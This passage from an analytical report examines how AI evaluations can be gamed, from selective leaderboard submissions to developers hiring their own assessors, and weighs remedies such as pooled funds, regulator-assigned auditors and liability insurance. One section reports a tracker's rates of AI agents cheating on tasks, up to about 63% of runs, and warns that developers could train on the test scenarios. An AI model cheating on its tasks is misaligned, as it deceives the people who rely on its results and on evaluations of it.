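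The point about fresh votes is correct if the versions' scores differ only by luck. In the example, the winning version's score would drift back to 1,300. But if the 27 versions differ in style, the winner may be the best at pleasing voters, and its advantage will last even if it is no more accurate or safer than the others. Fresh votes also don't help if customers get a different model from the one voters rated. Meta's high-ranking entry in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

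Several of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose own models compete on the leaderboard, but the remedies they propose would be easy to adopt. They want operators to cap the number of private versions at, say, three per developer and to stop developers from withdrawing results. The cap would limit how much developers benefit from luck, and publishing every result would let readers adjust for it.

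Safety trackers can avoid selective submission by testing released models without asking the developer. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the results included:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
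| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If each scenario counts equally, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the difference between the top two models, but not for the difference between 8% and 51%. Google has a model near each end of this list, so a company's name is a poor guide to how a particular product will behave.

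Gray Swan also does security testing for leading developers, so its ranking affects its current and potential customers. Developers who learn the scenarios can also train on them, which would make a low cheating rate weaker evidence of how the agent behaves elsewhere.

No AI law described so far requires a developer to appear on a public leaderboard. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with standardised methods and encourages the development of benchmarks, which may create some business for test writers. China's pass marks come closest to a compulsory benchmark, but companies compile their own questions, so the scores are not comparable. New York and Illinois require audits. An auditor may use a benchmark as evidence, but an existing free one is often enough, in which case its makers earn nothing from the mandate.

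### Letting developers choose a licensed assessor

In the main American proposals, developers choose and pay a licensed independent verification organisation. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) traces the idea to the scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and the policy writer Dean Ball's "private governance". The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire one of these organisations, which would report to federal overseers. Supporters argue that private experts understand AI better than legislators and can update standards faster, and that competition keeps them efficient.

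Weil objects that competition will reward leniency, as it did among credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Legal protection for certified developers, which California's SB 813 originally proposed, would make a lenient certificate even more valuable. Armilla's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* summarises Partnership on AI's similar concern that a blanket exemption from lawsuits might shift too much risk to the public while evaluation science is still weak.

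Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licences of lenient assessors. Weil thinks this defeats the purpose of outsourcing, because a government able to spot a bad technical judgement would have less need to outsource the work. That slightly overstates the problem, since checking a sample of judgements takes fewer experts than making all of them. But the government would still need some people as good as the assessors, and enough independence to act against an assessor that a powerful developer likes.

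Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay and buyers trust. Weil answers that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894 and needed accurate tests because they paid when buildings burned. Weil argues that it stays reliable today because the people who buy electrical goods are usually the people a faulty product would hurt, which is much less true of frontier AI.

### Paying assessors from a common fund

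Developers could instead pay into a fund that chooses and pays the assessors. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19–100 billion, that is about $10–50 million a year, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large American companies. They also propose rotating assessors after a set period and giving them a protected way to report interference.

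The formula has a gap because a company that builds data centres has large capital spending, while one that rents computing power may have little, even if its models are just as capable. A charge based on the computing power used for training would treat them more equally.

Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that competition authorities may worry when rivals pool their money, and the German carmakers' agreement on emissions equipment shows why. They propose that an independent non-profit run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, as the Meridian Institute initially did for the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund.

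That answer doesn't address a more basic weakness, which is that voluntary contributors can stop paying. A fund with six contributors might hesitate to send its strictest assessor to the largest of them. A law could make the contributions compulsory, and the fund would then work much like the central pool that paid auditors in the Gujarat trial.

### Having a regulator assign the assessor

Compulsory contributions do not determine who picks the assessor. Groves and colleagues note that, in other fields, an institution such as a government may appoint the auditor.

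The United States nearly did this for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex bonds. The final financial reform law replaced the board with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up an assignment system. Critics feared that investors would treat an assigned agency's rating as government-approved, and that agencies would have little reason to improve if they got work regardless of the quality of their ratings.

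Supporters answered the second criticism by proposing to give more work to agencies with better records. The Gujarat researchers similarly paid auditors according to their accuracy. Rewarding accuracy is harder with AI, because an assessor that wrongly calls a catastrophe unlikely will probably look right for years. Random assignment from a list of qualified assessors doesn't require a record of accuracy, but some assessors may know much less than others about the system they have to examine. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping separate lists for skills such as cybersecurity and biology.

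### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk. The insurer could hire the same experts a verification organisation would, or commission an independent firm, and make coverage depend on fixing problems. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge whether a model is safe. American car insurers already fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, because the insurers pay for many of those injuries.

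Sceptics doubt that insurers can price risks without a record of past losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before they had any record of losses, and that they can charge more when the evidence is thin. A developer that was hard to evaluate would then pay a higher premium, which would give it a reason to be more open. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole developer, with a new assessment after a major change such as a frontier training run.

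Insurance works worst for the largest disasters. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion in capital covers a developer whose model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But the insurer can't lose more than $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year, and competition will push the premium for this risk toward that figure. The insurer then has almost as little reason to look for the danger as an auditor who is paid a fixed fee.

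Weil accepts this and limits the proposal to harms that private insurers can pay for. For larger harms, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and the government would continue to oversee risks that premiums don't reflect. Weil also argues that many precautions, such as securing models against theft and containing them during tests, reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. Where they do, an insurer trying to prevent a $50 million claim would also make a catastrophe less likely. But a developer could satisfy that insurer without testing for dangers that have never led to a claim, so the government would have to oversee the catastrophic risks that are hardest for any assessor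 to measure.
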